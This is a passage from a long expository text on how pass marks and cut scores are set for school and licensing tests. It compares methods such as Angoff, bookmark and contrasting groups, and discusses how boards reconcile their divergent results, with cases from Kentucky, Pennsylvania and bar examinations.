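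Linn's claim applies only if someone wants to generalise across methods. The error is then the difference between one method's cut score and the average cut score from all the methods that person would accept, so there can be error without a true cut score. The standard deviations are only rough estimates because three methods are a very small sample, and nobody chose them at random.

Linn compared the error with the progress the law demanded. A state that started with about half its pupils proficient had to gain roughly four percentage points a year, about the size of the smallest standard deviation in Kentucky. This comparison overstates the problem, because a state that keeps the same test and cut score repeats any error in the cut score each year, so much of it cancels out when the state measures its progress. The error still matters when people compare different states or subjects, or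 ask what share of children can read well enough.

Comparisons between states were misleading. Under the law, each state calculated a starting percentage of proficient pupils, usually from the results of a school ranked about a fifth of the way up from the bottom. In grade 8 mathematics, the starting point was 7% in Arizona and 74.6% in North Carolina. On the national assessment, which used the same test in both states, 21% of Arizona's pupils and 30% of North Carolina's were proficient. Differences in tests, judges and political pressure contributed to the gap between the starting points, so it doesn't measure the effect of method alone. Linn thought that all these sources of variation had made the word "proficient" meaningless.

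### Uses that need a cut score and uses that do not

Unlike Glass, Linn didn't recommend giving up cut scores altogether. He distinguished between uses of a test that need one and uses that don't. A licensing board must either grant a license or refuse it, so it needs a cut score, as does a school that requires its pupils to pass a test before they graduate. But people also use performance standards to urge schools to improve, to illustrate goals and to hold schools to account, and Linn argued that none of these purposes requires a cut score.

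He also thought judges have a better basis for their decisions when the use is essential. A panel for a licensing exam knows it is protecting the public from incompetent practitioners, and it may know what share of candidates usually pass. The panels that set cut scores for state tests in the 1990s often had little to guide them except a general wish for high standards.

Linn suggested several ways to report the progress of a group without deciding who is proficient:

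- A state can divide the change in its average score by the standard deviation in a base year. If the standard deviation was 50 points and the average rises by 5, the improvement is 0.1 standard deviations.
- It can plot the whole distribution of scores for each year, so that readers can see how much weak, average and strong pupils have each improved.
- It can report how many pupils now score above the base year's median. If 75% do, the state has improved a great deal, and readers can compare it with a state where the figure is 55%.

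The third option does use a cut score, but its meaning is clear because half the pupils in the base year scored above it. Parents can't learn from any of these measures whether children know enough mathematics. Linn could accept this because he didn't think parents could learn it from the existing "proficient" labels either. He recognised that the law still required cut scores, and while it did, he wanted panels to see how pupils were performing and states to use more than one method.

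### From disagreement to arbitrariness

Disagreement between methods does not by itself show that a cut score is arbitrary. If two kitchen scales give different weights for the same bag of flour, at least one scale is wrong, but weight is not therefore arbitrary. A critic must also assume that there is no good reason to prefer one method's result to the other's. The critic must further assume that both methods were meant to represent the same performance standard, which Hambleton denied.

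The missing premise doesn't follow from the claim, which Glass and Linn both made, that there is no true cut score. There is no true body mass index at which a person becomes overweight, yet medical research gave the committee that lowered the threshold in 1998 good reasons to choose from a fairly narrow range. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101* uses drug doses as an example. If a drug does nothing below 30 units and has its full effect just above 30, the right dose is close to 30, and doctors only have to decide how much margin to add. If the effect grows slowly from 0 to 60 units, the evidence leaves a wide choice, and doctors have to weigh the benefits against side effects and cost.

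Glass had considered curves like these and thought that sharp bends would be rare in education. *Standard Setting 101* agrees that the curves for important exams are usually gradual. But Glass thought a choice that comes down to weighing costs and benefits was still arbitrary, while *Standard Setting 101* treats it as an ordinary policy decision that a board can make well or badly.

On either view, a cut score is more arbitrary when the available reasons leave a wider range of choices open, and that range differs greatly from one test to another. Writing in The Bar Examiner in 2002, Kane rejected Glass's general conclusion because the demands of some jobs restrict the cut score to a narrow range. American fire departments used to have minimum heights and weights, and courts threw out such rules because employers couldn't show that they had much to do with the work. Researchers later estimated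 that firefighting requires an aerobic capacity of about 33.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. (Kane's article has milligrams, evidently a slip.) A department might reasonably ask for more, since fitness declines with age, but it would have trouble defending half that figure or double it. If two methods gave very different cut scores for this test, one of them would probably have gone wrong. For a school-leaving mathematics test, Kane thought there was no compelling reason to choose one level over another, so disagreement between methods is much stronger evidence there that the cut score is arbitrary.

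The argument is also weaker where someone has to set a cut score. Only the first of Glass's two options, making the cut score less arbitrary, is then available. His preferred measure, change, doesn't help a licensing board, because a trainee surgeon who has improved enormously may still be unsafe. Glass also criticised licensing exams, claiming that the demand for workers determined their cut scores much more than any defensible judgment of competence. Some of Shepard's examples support this claim. Georgia set a deliberately low cut score for a teacher certification exam, then dropped it when too few candidates passed during a teacher shortage. The committee for a national landscape architecture exam switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to pass more people.

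Shepard found this less damning than Glass might have. Where a panel can't say whether people in a certain range of scores are competent, she thought it sensible to choose a cut score within that range by looking directly at how many would pass. For a board in this position, the disagreement between methods shows how many candidates' results depend on the choice. In one study that Shepard cites, Nedelsky's method failed 23% of candidates in general surgery and a version of Ebel's failed 46%, so nearly a quarter of the candidates would pass under one method and fail under the other. A board that refused to set a cut score would still have to decide whom to license. It would have to license everyone, license no one, or admit the highest scorers until it ran out of places, in which case the number of places would set the cut score.

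## The view that several methods should be used and reconciled

A board that has to set a cut score can at least find out how much the score depends on the method. Around 1980, Ronald Hambleton, Stephen Koffler and Lorrie Shepard each suggested using several methods on the same test. Jaeger endorsed the idea in his 1989 review, where he said it might be prudent to try more than one method and then consider all the results, together with "extra-statistical factors", before choosing a cut score. Linn repeated this advice in 2003 for states whose laws required cut scores, although he would have preferred most of them to report their results in other ways.

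Supporters of this view can agree with Glass and Linn that no cut score is the true one. They still think a board will decide better if it knows the range of cut scores that accepted methods produce than if it has one number and doesn't know how strict it is.

### What a second method adds

A board that uses one method gets a cut score and usually some measure of how closely the judges agreed, but neither shows whether another method would have been stricter. On the grade 8 reading test in Kansas, a board using Nedelsky's method would have set the cut at 28, and a board using Ebel's would have set it at 48. The cuts could differ this much even if the judges on each panel were careful and unanimous.

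Pennsylvania had a similar experience when it set cut scores for six school tests in 2001, using the bookmark and borderline group methods. Statisticians can calculate a standard error for a bookmark cut from the disagreement among the judges. It estimates how far the cut would typically move if a new panel of the same size repeated the exercise. According to Zwerling, in *The Performance Levels and Associated Cut Scores on the Pennsylvania System of School Assessment*, the borderline group method put the failing line more than three standard errors above the bookmark line on all three reading tests. A new bookmark panel would almost never land that far away, so the standard error gave no hint of what another method would produce. (Zwerling worked for the state's teachers' union, which was in litigation over a law that used these tests to label school districts as failing. His calculations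 use the state's own figures.)

Shepard argued that exams for graduation or professional licensing need a "composite approach" because every method is fallible. She compared this to triangulation in research, where investigators use several imperfect measures of the same thing. In her view, every embarrassing cut score people had cited came from ignoring either what the test demanded or how many people would pass.

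Her examples include failures in both directions. Koffler (1980), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Setting Proficiency Standards*, compared cut scores from two types of procedure. Shepard reports that on New Jersey's grade 11 mathematics test, the contrasting groups method produced a cut score that every pupil would have passed. The pupils whom teachers considered competent and incompetent had such similar scores that the statistical analysis could not usefully separate them. One possible reason is that the weakest pupils had already dropped out, so teachers put merely marginal pupils in the lower group.

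Schoon, Gullion and Ferrara found that panels rating questions by Ebel's and Nedelsky's methods often set cuts that would have failed more than half the candidates, all of whom had completed accredited courses and supervised practical work. A board that used only the panel's ratings would have had no warning from the exercise itself that something was wrong.

Shepard proposes using the methods for different purposes. Judges rate the questions by Angoff's or Jaeger's method, look at how test takers performed, and separately estimate how many will fail. If the judges don't know the test takers well, a contrasting groups study then checks whether the proposed cut score separates people whom others consider competent from those they don't.

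### Kentucky's eighteen tests

Kentucky followed Jaeger's advice in its 2000 standard-setting exercise. Committees of teachers considered the results of the bookmark, Jaeger–Mills and contrasting groups methods on all 18 tests, then recommended final cut scores to the state board of education. The cut scores divided pupils into novice, apprentice, proficient and distinguished levels. Linn called the exercise an excellent example of Jaeger's advice in practice.

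The table compares the committees' results with those of the three methods on five of the tests, as percentages of pupils who were proficient or better. The bottom row gives averages calculated from Linn's figures.

| Test | Bookmark | Jaeger–Mills | Contrasting groups | Average of the three | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary reading | 56.5% | 15.3% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| Elementary arts and humanities | 15.3% | 11.0% | 24.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |
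| Middle school reading | 61.0% | 10.5% | 22.7% | 31.4% | 51.0% |
| Middle school science | 50.6% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| High school mathematics | 10.9% | 10.9% | 25.9% | 15.9% | 26.3% |
| All 18 tests | 34.8% | 12.4% | 25.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% |

In elementary reading, slightly more pupils counted as proficient under the committee's cut score than under any of the three methods. This happened on six of the 18 tests, always by less than one percentage point. Differences that small probably come from something like rounding to a whole test score rather than a decision to be more lenient. The committees' cut scores never classified fewer pupils as proficient than the strictest method did.

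The committees often stayed close to one method instead of compromising between them, and on nine of the 18 tests their result was within a point of a single method's. Across all 18, their result was closest to the bookmark result on 12 tests, to the contrasting groups result on six, and never to the Jaeger–Mills result, which was the strictest on average. On 16 tests, the committees classified more pupils as proficient than a simple average of the three methods would have.

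They may have had good reasons. In elementary social studies, for example, the Jaeger–Mills method made only 4.5% of pupils proficient, and teachers might reasonably have found that hard to believe. But the same pattern would appear if the committees had simply disliked low percentages. (Green, Trimble and Lewis published an account of the exercise in 2003. Green and Lewis had also helped to invent the bookmark method.)

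Linn considered whether the disagreement between methods still mattered, since Kentucky didn't adopt any one method's results unchanged. He answered with figures that H. D. Hoover had collected from national tests whose publishers had set their cut scores with great care and expense. In grade 4 reading, three commercial tests classed 24%, 40% and 55% of American pupils as proficient, and the national assessment classed 31%. These figures show that careful organisations can set very different standards, but not that reconciling methods fails, because the organisations used different tests and may have meant different things by "proficient". A better check on Kentucky's process would be to give the same three sets of results to new committees and see whether they recommended similar cuts.

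### Fifteen criteria for weighing the results

Susan Davis-Becker and Chad Buckendahl think the people who organise standard-setting exercises should help boards interpret divergent results. In their experience, a board without guidance may choose a cut score near 70% or one that gives a comfortable pass rate. In *Using the Results of Multiple Standard Setting Methods to Inform Policy*, they draw 15 criteria from earlier guidelines and apply them to two real cases with the identifying details disguised.

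One school district set three cut scores on a mathematics test to divide pupils into Levels 1 to 4, with Level 2 counting as proficient. The judges, educators from the district, first estimated what percentage of pupils belonged at each level, and the organisers found the cuts that would produce those percentages. This simplified Hofstee's method by leaving out the questions about acceptable cut scores. The judges then completed two rounds of the yes/no Angoff method. Finally, in a version of the contrasting groups method, they assigned each pupil on their own class lists to a level, and the organisers put each cut midway between the average scores of neighbouring levels.

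| | Simplified Hofstee | Yes/no Angoff | Contrasting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut for Level 2 | 30% | 34% | 48% |
| Cut for Level 3 | 62% | 66% | 63% |
| Cut for Level 4 | 85% | 95% | 77% |
| Pupils at Level 1 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| Pupils at Level 4 | 30% | 8% | 42% |

The methods give nearly the same result at Level 3, but five times as many pupils would reach Level 4 under the contrasting groups cut as under the Angoff cut. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl judged the three exercises as follows.

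| Criterion | Simplified Hofstee | Yes/no Angoff | Contrasting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qualified judges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Representative panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Judges understood the test, its use and the pupils | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Judges understood the performance levels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Proper training in the method | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Method suited to the test and the judges | No | Yes | Yes |
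| 7. Method followed, or changed for good reason | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Judges could revise their decisions | No | Yes | No |
| 9. Judges saw data such as question difficulty | No | Yes | No |
| 10. Judges reported understanding and confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11. Judges broadly agreed | Not at Level 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 12. Ratings of questions matched their difficulty | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable |
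| 13. Ratings of pupils matched other measures | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| 14. Reasonable descriptions of the levels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15. Believable share of pupils at each level | No | Yes | Yes |

The criteria differ in importance, so the number of yeses isn't a score. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl point out that using unqualified judges would ruin an exercise, but failing to survey the judges about their confidence would not.

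They found little support for the Hofstee results, which put no pupils at Level 1. For Level 2, they would advise the board to aim for the middle of the range between the other two cuts, 34% and 48%, if it considered those two methods equally credible. They suspected that the cut from rating questions was too low and the contrasting groups cut too high. The judges knew that the results would reflect on them, so they had a motive to keep the proficient cut low when they rated the questions. When they classified pupils, they had probably put some Level 2 pupils at Level 1, which raised the contrasting groups cut.

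At Level 4, the suspected errors were reversed. The judges had probably put too many pupils at Level 4, which pulled the contrasting groups cut down to 77%, while the Angoff cut of 95% may have been too high because it was close to the top of the scale. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl again recommended a cut in the middle.

This reasoning supports a cut somewhere between the two results. The midpoint is the best choice only if both methods were off by about the same amount, which the 15 criteria can't show. The midpoint for Level 4 is 86%, only one point from the Hofstee cut that had the weakest support.

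In their other case, 40 judges set a cut score for a national licensing exam. Half used the yes/no Angoff method first and then the bookmark method, and the other half used them in the opposite order. The Angoff cut was 59%, which would have failed 25% of candidates, and the bookmark cut was 55%, which would have failed 13%. The organisers used raw scores instead of the item response theory usual in the bookmark procedure, which counted against the bookmark cut.

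Davis-Becker and Buckendahl gave the Angoff result more emphasis, mainly because its failure rate was closer to past results and to what teachers on the training programmes expected. That is sensible if the teachers know which candidates are ready to practise. But it means using a third source of evidence to decide between the two methods, and a board that wants to keep its usual failure rate could cite the same criterion.

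### Rules for combining the results

A board can also combine its results by a fixed rule. The table applies five simple rules to the school district's cuts.

| Rule | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cut | 30.0% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Median | 34.0% | 63.0% | 85.0% |
| Average of all three | 37.3% | 63.7% | 85.7% |
| Average with double weight for Angoff | 36.5% | 64.3% | 88.0% |
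| Average of Angoff and contrasting groups | 41.0% | 64.5% | 86.0% |

Taking the lowest cut score protects people from failing merely because the board chose a strict method. But the most lenient method alone then determines the result, however weak the evidence for that method. For Level 2, that would be the simplified Hofstee method.

The other four rules give cuts for Level 4 that are only 3 points apart, although the methods are 18 points apart. At Level 2, the rules differ by 7 points and the methods again by 18. So the board still has to choose a rule, but the choice matters less here than it would have in Kentucky. For elementary reading there, the median of the three methods would have classified 29.4% of pupils as proficient and the average 33.7%, while the committee settled on a cut that classified 57.2% as proficient.

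**Averages.** The case for averaging is that the methods' errors should partly cancel out. If a board treats its methods as a random sample of all those it would accept, as Linn's argument suggests, the standard error of their average is

s / √k,

where s is the standard deviation of the results and k is the number of methods. The standard deviations for Kentucky's 18 tests average about 12.9 percentage points, so an average of three methods would have a standard error of roughly 7.5. Reducing it to 4 points would take ten or eleven methods, and few boards would consider that many acceptable, let alone pay for them.

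A board also has to decide whether to average the cut scores or the failure rates. Suppose two methods set cuts of 50 and 70 on the earlier bell-curve test, failing 2.3% and 50% of examinees. Averaging the cuts gives 60, which fails 15.9%, while averaging the failure rates gives 26.1%, which requires a cut of about 63.6.

Averaging cut scores with equal weights makes sense only if the methods deserve equal trust. Pennsylvania gave equal weight to its bookmark and borderline group cuts, but Zwerling found that the borderline group cut for failing grade 11 reading came from the scores of only two pupils statewide. The corresponding bookmark panel had 20 members.

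If two methods had independent errors of known size, the best weights would be proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of a method's error. A method with half the error of another would get four times the weight. Nobody knows σ for a standard-setting method, since disagreement among the judges accounts for only part of the error. But even a rough version of this weighting would give almost no weight to a cut score based on two pupils.

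Geisinger and McCormick suggested in 2010 that boards might decide in advance how much weight to give each method. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl object that nobody can know how good the evidence for each method will be until the exercises are over. Pennsylvania's reading surveys support this objection, since officials could hardly have known that only two schools would return the grade 11 survey. But a board that waits for the results can adjust the weights to get the cut score it wants. It could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance on what would count against an exercise, such as falling short of a minimum number of pupils, and asking someone who hasn't seen the cut scores to apply those criteria.

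An organiser can give the board a range instead of combining the results, showing the highest and lowest cuts and how many people would fail at each. In the licensing case, the board would see that the choice of cut decides whether 12% of candidates pass. It could then compare the harm of passing unqualified people with the harm of failing qualified ones. Shepard doubted that boards could put an exact figure on this comparison, so she advised them to try several plausible ratios, such as two to one and three to one, and see how the pass rate changes.

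Adding another method can widen the range of cut scores but never narrow it. In Kansas, the Angoff, Ebel and contrasting groups methods gave cut scores from 39 to 48 for grade 8 reading, and adding Nedelsky's method extended the range down to 28. A board shouldn't treat the ends of the range as limits on what is reasonable, because they depend on which methods the organiser happened to try.

Hofstee's method is a systematic way to choose a cut score within a range, using limits on both the cut score and the failure rate. Korte (1987), in *A Comparison of Four Methods for Setting C min. and C max*, tried it on three high school graduation tests in a Midwestern city. He obtained the highest and lowest acceptable cut scores in four ways: from a form of Angoff's method, from contrasting groups, from a borderline group and by asking judges directly.

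The resulting cuts were similar and changed little when Korte varied the acceptable failure rates. But even small changes in the cuts greatly changed the number of pupils who failed. In several cases, Hofstee's line did not cross the curve of actual failure rates, so Korte had to find another solution. A board could use the same procedure with the results of two methods as its upper and lower limits, as long as it chose the acceptable failure rates before seeing the effect of each cut.

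### Objections to using several methods

Few testing programmes follow Jaeger's advice, and Linn attributes this to cost. Each additional method needs time from the judges and organisers, and sometimes a new panel or a survey of teachers. Shepard recommended the composite approach only for certification, where mistakes are serious and hard to correct. She expected classroom teachers to combine judgment about the material with experience of pupils more informally.

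A second method can take less time than the first. The judges of the Korean radiology exam needed only 70 minutes for the bookmark and Hofstee methods together. But agreement between methods means less when the same judges have just used them all.

Another complaint, raised by Cizek and Bunch in 2007, is that boards don't know what to do with conflicting results. They would rather organisers found the one method best suited to the test. The 15 criteria help a board recognise a badly run exercise, but they are less help when two well-run exercises disagree. The board must then rely on a rule, such as taking the midpoint, or on its own view of which mistakes are worse.

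Critics can also say that several results let officials choose whichever number suits them. Korte noted that boards often set a cut score by judging the test's content and then adjust it until the failure rate looks acceptable. He warned that unsystematic adjustments could be capricious, the kind of arbitrariness Popham and Hambleton had said careful panels could avoid.

In March 2001, Pennsylvania officials averaged the bookmark and borderline group cuts. In April, they raised most of the averages by a quarter of a standard error and lowered three. Zwerling found no written reason for the averaging beyond a wish to "maximize standard setting accuracy", and officials explained the adjustments only by saying they wanted to set a high bar. Across the six tests, the average failure rate was 20.6% with the bookmark cuts, 29.2% with the borderline group cuts and 26.2% with the final cuts. The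 final cuts produced over 42,000 more failures than the bookmark cuts. Most of this increase probably came from giving the two methods equal weight rather than from the April adjustments.

Using only one method wouldn't have removed this freedom, because officials can choose the method for its likely result, as the landscape architecture committee did. With several sets of results on file, outsiders can at least calculate how each decision changed the failure rate. Daniel Lewis, who ran Pennsylvania's bookmark exercise, advised that anyone who adjusts a panel's cut score should state the reason explicitly and document the information behind it.

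These safeguards depend on officials releasing the records in time. In Pennsylvania, the contractor's technical reports reached the education department more than four months after the state board adopted the cut scores. Zwerling's union saw the documents only in October, after filing a request under the state's right-to-know law.

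## The view that the methods answer different questions

Boards that use several methods usually hope that the results will be close. In a passage that Tavakol and colleagues quote, Robert Brennan, a measurement researcher at the University of Iowa, saw "little logical or empirical justification" for assuming that different methods will or should give the same result. He saw no "Holy Grail" to find and thought it mattered more to interpret each result accurately.

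Andrew and Hecht argued from their 1976 study that the methods rest on different assumptions, so a change of method should change the pass mark. Glass drew a harsher conclusion, using the same study as evidence against cut scores.

### Different tasks and different information

An Angoff judge estimates how hard each test question would be for an imagined person, and never has to decide whether any particular person is competent. A contrasting-groups judge makes that decision about real people, perhaps after teaching them for a year, and doesn't need to know what is on the test or estimate how hard the questions are.

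Judging a whole person also involves weighing strengths against weaknesses. Kane, in The Bar Examiner, imagines one candidate who is very good at one activity and poor at another, a second with the opposite pattern, and others who do about equally well at both. Angoff's method handles these cases by addition, so a candidate can make up for poor answers on criminal law with good ones on contracts. Someone judging the same candidate as a whole might decide that the weakness in criminal law is serious enough to rule them out.

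The two methods can give different cut scores even if every judgment is correct. In the pharmacy example, 61% of the trainees were qualified. When most trainees are qualified, one who scores slightly below the typical borderline trainee may well be a qualified trainee who had a bad day. This tends to put the contrasting-groups cut below the Angoff cut.

But a difference in tasks doesn't by itself explain why two methods disagree. A forester can work out a tree's height from its shadow or measure it with a tape, and expects the same answer both times. Brennan's view also requires that standard-setting methods have no common target like the tree's height. *Standard Setting Methods as Measurement Processes* proposes that they do have one, which is the judges' own picture of how someone at the threshold of a level would perform. It compares standard-setting methods to the techniques psychologists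 use to measure how strong a sensation seems. If a panel has one clear picture and two methods give different numbers, at least one method presumably measures it poorly.

The judges of the Korean radiology exam set an Angoff cut higher than the maximum they said they would accept, a result that is a hard case for both accounts. The mismatch could be a measurement error. The two answers could also be consistent, because judges predict what the borderline candidate would score under Angoff's method and say what pass mark they would tolerate under Hofstee's.

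### Choosing a method to fit the test

People who don't expect methods to agree can't use agreement to defend a cut score. They advise choosing a method that suits the test and the decision, carrying it out well, and being ready to explain the choice. The American testing profession's 1999 guidelines, which Cizek and colleagues quote, say that no single method can serve all tests or purposes.

Cizek and Bunch go further in preferring a single method. According to *Using the Results of Multiple Standard Setting Methods to Inform Policy*, they thought any given application probably had a best method. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl reply that no method is best, although one can be better than another in a given situation. These positions are closer than they sound, and the practical difference is whether to use the second-best method as well. Cizek and Bunch would leave it out, while Davis-Becker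 and Buckendahl would often include it because a board may learn more from judgments of both questions and people.

In *Setting Cut-Scores*, Ricker (2006) rated Angoff's method on criteria that Berk published in 1986, including criteria for technical quality. A rating of 1 meant that the method did not meet the criterion, and a 3 meant that it fully met it.

| Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|
| Classifies examinees appropriately | 2 |
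| Takes account of how examinees perform | 2, or 3 if judges see the likely results |
| Takes account of what examinees were taught | 1 |
| Is statistically sound | 3 |
| Identifies the true standard, allowing for measurement error | 2 |
| Provides evidence that the decisions are valid | 2 |

The lowest rating would matter to a school district whose pupils had followed different courses. But Ricker thought an organiser could deal with this by choosing judges who knew what the pupils had been taught, so the rating isn't a decisive reason to use another method. Most of the other weaknesses also depend partly on how the organiser runs the exercise. Ricker asked which methods are most appropriate "or perhaps least inappropriate" for a given test.

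### Kane's case for judging candidates in bar examinations

Kane made a much more specific argument for bar examinations, which American states use to decide who may practise law. The purpose of a licence is to protect the public, so he thought the pass mark should depend on what competent practice requires. His view is consistent with a 1957 US Supreme Court ruling that a state may demand high qualifications of lawyers, but only if they have a rational connection with fitness to practise.

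The demands of practice don't determine the standard for lawyers as closely as they do for firefighters. In the essay collection *Clearing the Bar* (Kane, Merritt and colleagues, 2001), Kane says that a licensing exam's pass mark is much harder to determine than the number of life jackets a ship needs. But lawyers have shared, mostly unwritten expectations of one another, and experienced lawyers apply them whenever they assess a colleague's work.

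Kane thought examinee-centered methods made better use of lawyers' experience in judging real people's work. In Angoff's method, they judge a hypothetical candidate, who "is an abstraction", and test questions that are not samples of legal practice.

*Conducting Examinee-Centered Standard-Setting Studies* (Kane, 2002) describes his proposed study in detail. It takes two or three days. The 10 to 20 judges might include lawyers who supervise new colleagues, law teachers who also practise, and courtroom judges. They first agree on a rough description of minimal competence, which they can revise as they work. They then read three or four exam essays by each of 50 to 100 candidates and rate each candidate's essays as a whole. On one scale, from 2 to 8, a 3 is a clear fail, a 5 just passes and a 7 is a clear pass. The organiser averages each candidate's ratings and then, as in borderline regression,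 sets the cut at the exam score that corresponds to a 5.

The link to practice is still indirect. Kane concedes that organisers generally can't measure how candidates perform in actual practice, so the judges read exam essays instead. A realistic essay question is closer to a lawyer's work than a multiple-choice question is, but the study can't show that candidates who write adequate essays will serve their clients adequately.

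Even when judges read candidates' work, the cut score depends on exactly what the organiser asks them to judge. Stephen Klein, a consultant to several states, had experts judge bar exam essays one at a time. He assumed that the percentage of candidates who pass the exam should match the percentage of essays that passed, and found the pass mark that would produce this result. He also considered the judgments of the exam's graders and the pass marks in other states. In *Clearing the Bar*, the law professor Deborah Merritt objected to the assumption because the essays test different fields of law, so a competent candidate may fail several. Delaware, one of the strictest states, let candidates fail five of their twelve essays.

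Suppose 65% of essays are good enough and a candidate's results on twelve essays are independent. About 79% of candidates would then pass at least seven essays. If 50% of essays were good enough, 39% of candidates would. The share of adequate essays therefore need not equal the share of adequate candidates, although the real gaps would be smaller because real results are not fully independent. Merritt thought Klein's method might work if the experts judged all of a candidate's essays together, and Kane's design comes close to this.

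### Why neither family can check the other

Even if judgments of real people are closer to practice, Kane gives a reason not to assume that they are correct and that any method that disagrees is wrong. Judges are supposed to compare each performance with the performance standard, but he expected the mix of performances to influence them. A panel that sees only poor work will probably set the pass mark low enough for somebody to pass, and one that sees only the best work will probably set it very high.

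He therefore prefers a representative sample of candidates when a panel considers the full range of scores. This is the natural approach for a new exam such as the NextGen bar exam. Gundersen (2023), in *Standard Setting for the NextGen Bar Exam*, explains that the exam's new score scale requires new pass marks, and announces a national standard-setting exercise for spring 2025.

To check an existing pass mark with less work, Kane suggests using only candidates who scored within 10 or 20 points of it. By his own reasoning, this could favour the existing pass mark, because judges who are reluctant to pass or fail nearly everyone will tend to draw the line near the middle of the sample, and the sample is centred on that mark.

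Judges who know the test takers personally may have other biases. The Bar Examiner's *Standards?* says that judges have a conflict of interest when they set standards for students they have taught. Yet in a school, teachers usually know the test takers best. If the organiser excludes them to avoid bias, the contrasting groups method loses its best source of information.

Test-centered methods can't be the benchmark either. Tavakol and colleagues cite research in which judges expected too much of students on hard questions and too little on easy ones. The National Academy of Education called Angoff's method fundamentally flawed because it relies on judgments "that are virtually impossible to make". Its defenders answered that no other method was as easy to use, as technically sound and as well researched. So when an Angoff panel and a group of teachers set different cut scores, neither result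 is reliable enough to prove the other wrong.

### Whether choosing a method means choosing a policy

The main objection to this view is that it gives the organiser too much power. If each method defines its own standard, whoever picks the method has partly decided who will pass before the judges have met, through what looks like a technical decision. The usual distinction between the performance standard, which Ricker treats as a matter of policy, and the cut score that implements it holds only if different methods would implement the same policy. Some people say that methods shouldn't be compared. Glass had already challenged them to explain why one method is preferable to another, because he thought there was otherwise no reason to accept either.

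Familiar labels make the problem worse. Brennan (2004), in *Revolutions and Evolutions in Current Educational Testing*, shared Linn's concern that states meant different things by "proficient", and pointed out that only one of two schools with equally good readers could face sanctions. The same concern applies to differences between methods. Anyone who thinks each method sets its own standard should be reluctant to call a child "proficient" without saying how the cut score was set, and so has to give up the more general meaning Linn wanted the word to have.

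The usual reply is that choosing a method is indeed a policy decision, one that people can debate openly like any other. Kane agrees that a bar exam's pass mark is a matter of public policy. He wants the officials responsible for it to help design the standard-setting study, and he quotes Brennan's warning that measurement specialists can't shield them from critics who disagree with their values.

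Merritt's criticism of Klein shows how useful an open argument can be. She identified an assumption in his method and tested it against exam results from Ohio, where scores on different essays were only weakly related. Nobody could have tested the method used in Illinois because, by her account, the state's supreme court raised the pass mark without revealing its method or inviting public comment. But Merritt also objected to the results, because she thought an exam that failed about a third of graduates from accredited law schools defied common sense. People who dislike a failure rate have a motive to look for faults in the method behind it.

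The reply is harder to defend when two methods fit equally well. In the school district that Davis-Becker and Buckendahl studied, the yes/no Angoff method and the contrasting groups method both suited the test and the judges, yet their cut scores for Level 2 were 14 points apart. The advice to choose a suitable method can't settle which of these to use. Each exercise also had its own weaknesses.

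Other tests probably raise the same difficulty. Cizek and colleagues consider the contrasting groups method highly appropriate for tests that mix question formats and need several cut scores, and they list the same uses among the advantages of the bookmark method. Kentucky needed three cut scores on each test and tried both methods, which often gave very different results.

A board in this position can still defend its choice if it knows which question it wants to answer. The district's teachers classified pupils by their performance throughout the school year, so their judgments suit a board that wants the levels to reflect a year's work. A board that wants to certify only what pupils can do on the test's mathematics questions has a reason to prefer Angoff's method. Either board can give its reason before anyone has seen a cut score.

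If the board has no such preference, it has to consider the pupils whose results depend on the choice, a tenth of the total in this district, and decide which kind of mistake would be worse. It can debate that openly too, but it is then choosing between cut scores, and the merits of the methods no longer help it decide.

Outside evidence might help a board choose between the methods. Ricker describes a 1991 study in which Woehr and colleagues compared Angoff's method with six others. The methods that relied on judgments of test content, including Angoff's, led to more incorrect pass/fail decisions than the rest. But counting incorrect decisions requires a separate measure of who is competent, and a board that trusted such a measure could use it to set the cut score directly.

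## Whether the method or the panel causes the gap

All three views assume that the choice of method causes the gap between two cut scores. But in many comparison studies, each method had its own panel, so the judges differed too. If five teachers using Angoff's method set a pass mark of 70 and five others using Nedelsky's method set one of 55, the first five may simply be stricter.

Method variance is the spread in cut scores that comes from the choice of method, and panel variance is the spread that comes from the choice of judges. When each method has a single panel of its own, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each kind of variance.

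Of the ten studies that Bontempo and colleagues collected in 1998, six used different judges for each method, and four used the same judges for both. Some of the separate panels were tiny. In Mills and Melican's study of two teaching examinations, 10 and 13 judges used Angoff's method, but only three and four used Nedelsky's.

### Panels that used the same method

In 1980, Jaeger and three colleagues had separate panels of teachers, school administrators and counselors use the same method to set passing scores in North Carolina. Linn reports that the share of students who would have failed ranged from 9% to 30% in reading and from 14.4% to 71.1% in mathematics, depending on the panel.

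The highest failure rate was 3.3 times the lowest in reading and 4.9 times the lowest in mathematics. Both ratios are larger than 2.74, the median ratio Jaeger later found when he compared different methods. If each of these panels had used a different method, the results would have looked like strong evidence that the methods disagree.

But the three panels came from different occupations. Teachers and counselors may have different ideas about what a student needs to know, in which case the gap reflects a real disagreement about the performance standard. The study therefore shows how much a cut score can depend on the kinds of people an organiser invites, but not how far apart the cut scores from two panels of teachers would be.

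Which judges happen to be chosen matters much less when they all come from one population. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty (1991), in *Procedures for Eliciting and Using Judgments of the Value of Observed Behaviors*, note that the standard error of a cut score shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. They compare it with the test's standard error, the typical distance between a person's observed score and true score. If the cut score's standard error is half the test's, the combined error is √1.25, or 1.12, times the test's error alone. If it is a tenth, the combined error is only 1.005 times the test's. In two studies of American teaching examinations, panels of 20 to 30 judges came closer to the second case than the first.

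This calculation assumes that the judges decide more or less independently. Most panels discuss their ratings between rounds, and Linn notes that the final ratings then depend on one another, so the spread among them no longer shows how much another panel might differ. The discussion leader may also influence the result, and adding judges to the same panel does not reduce that influence.

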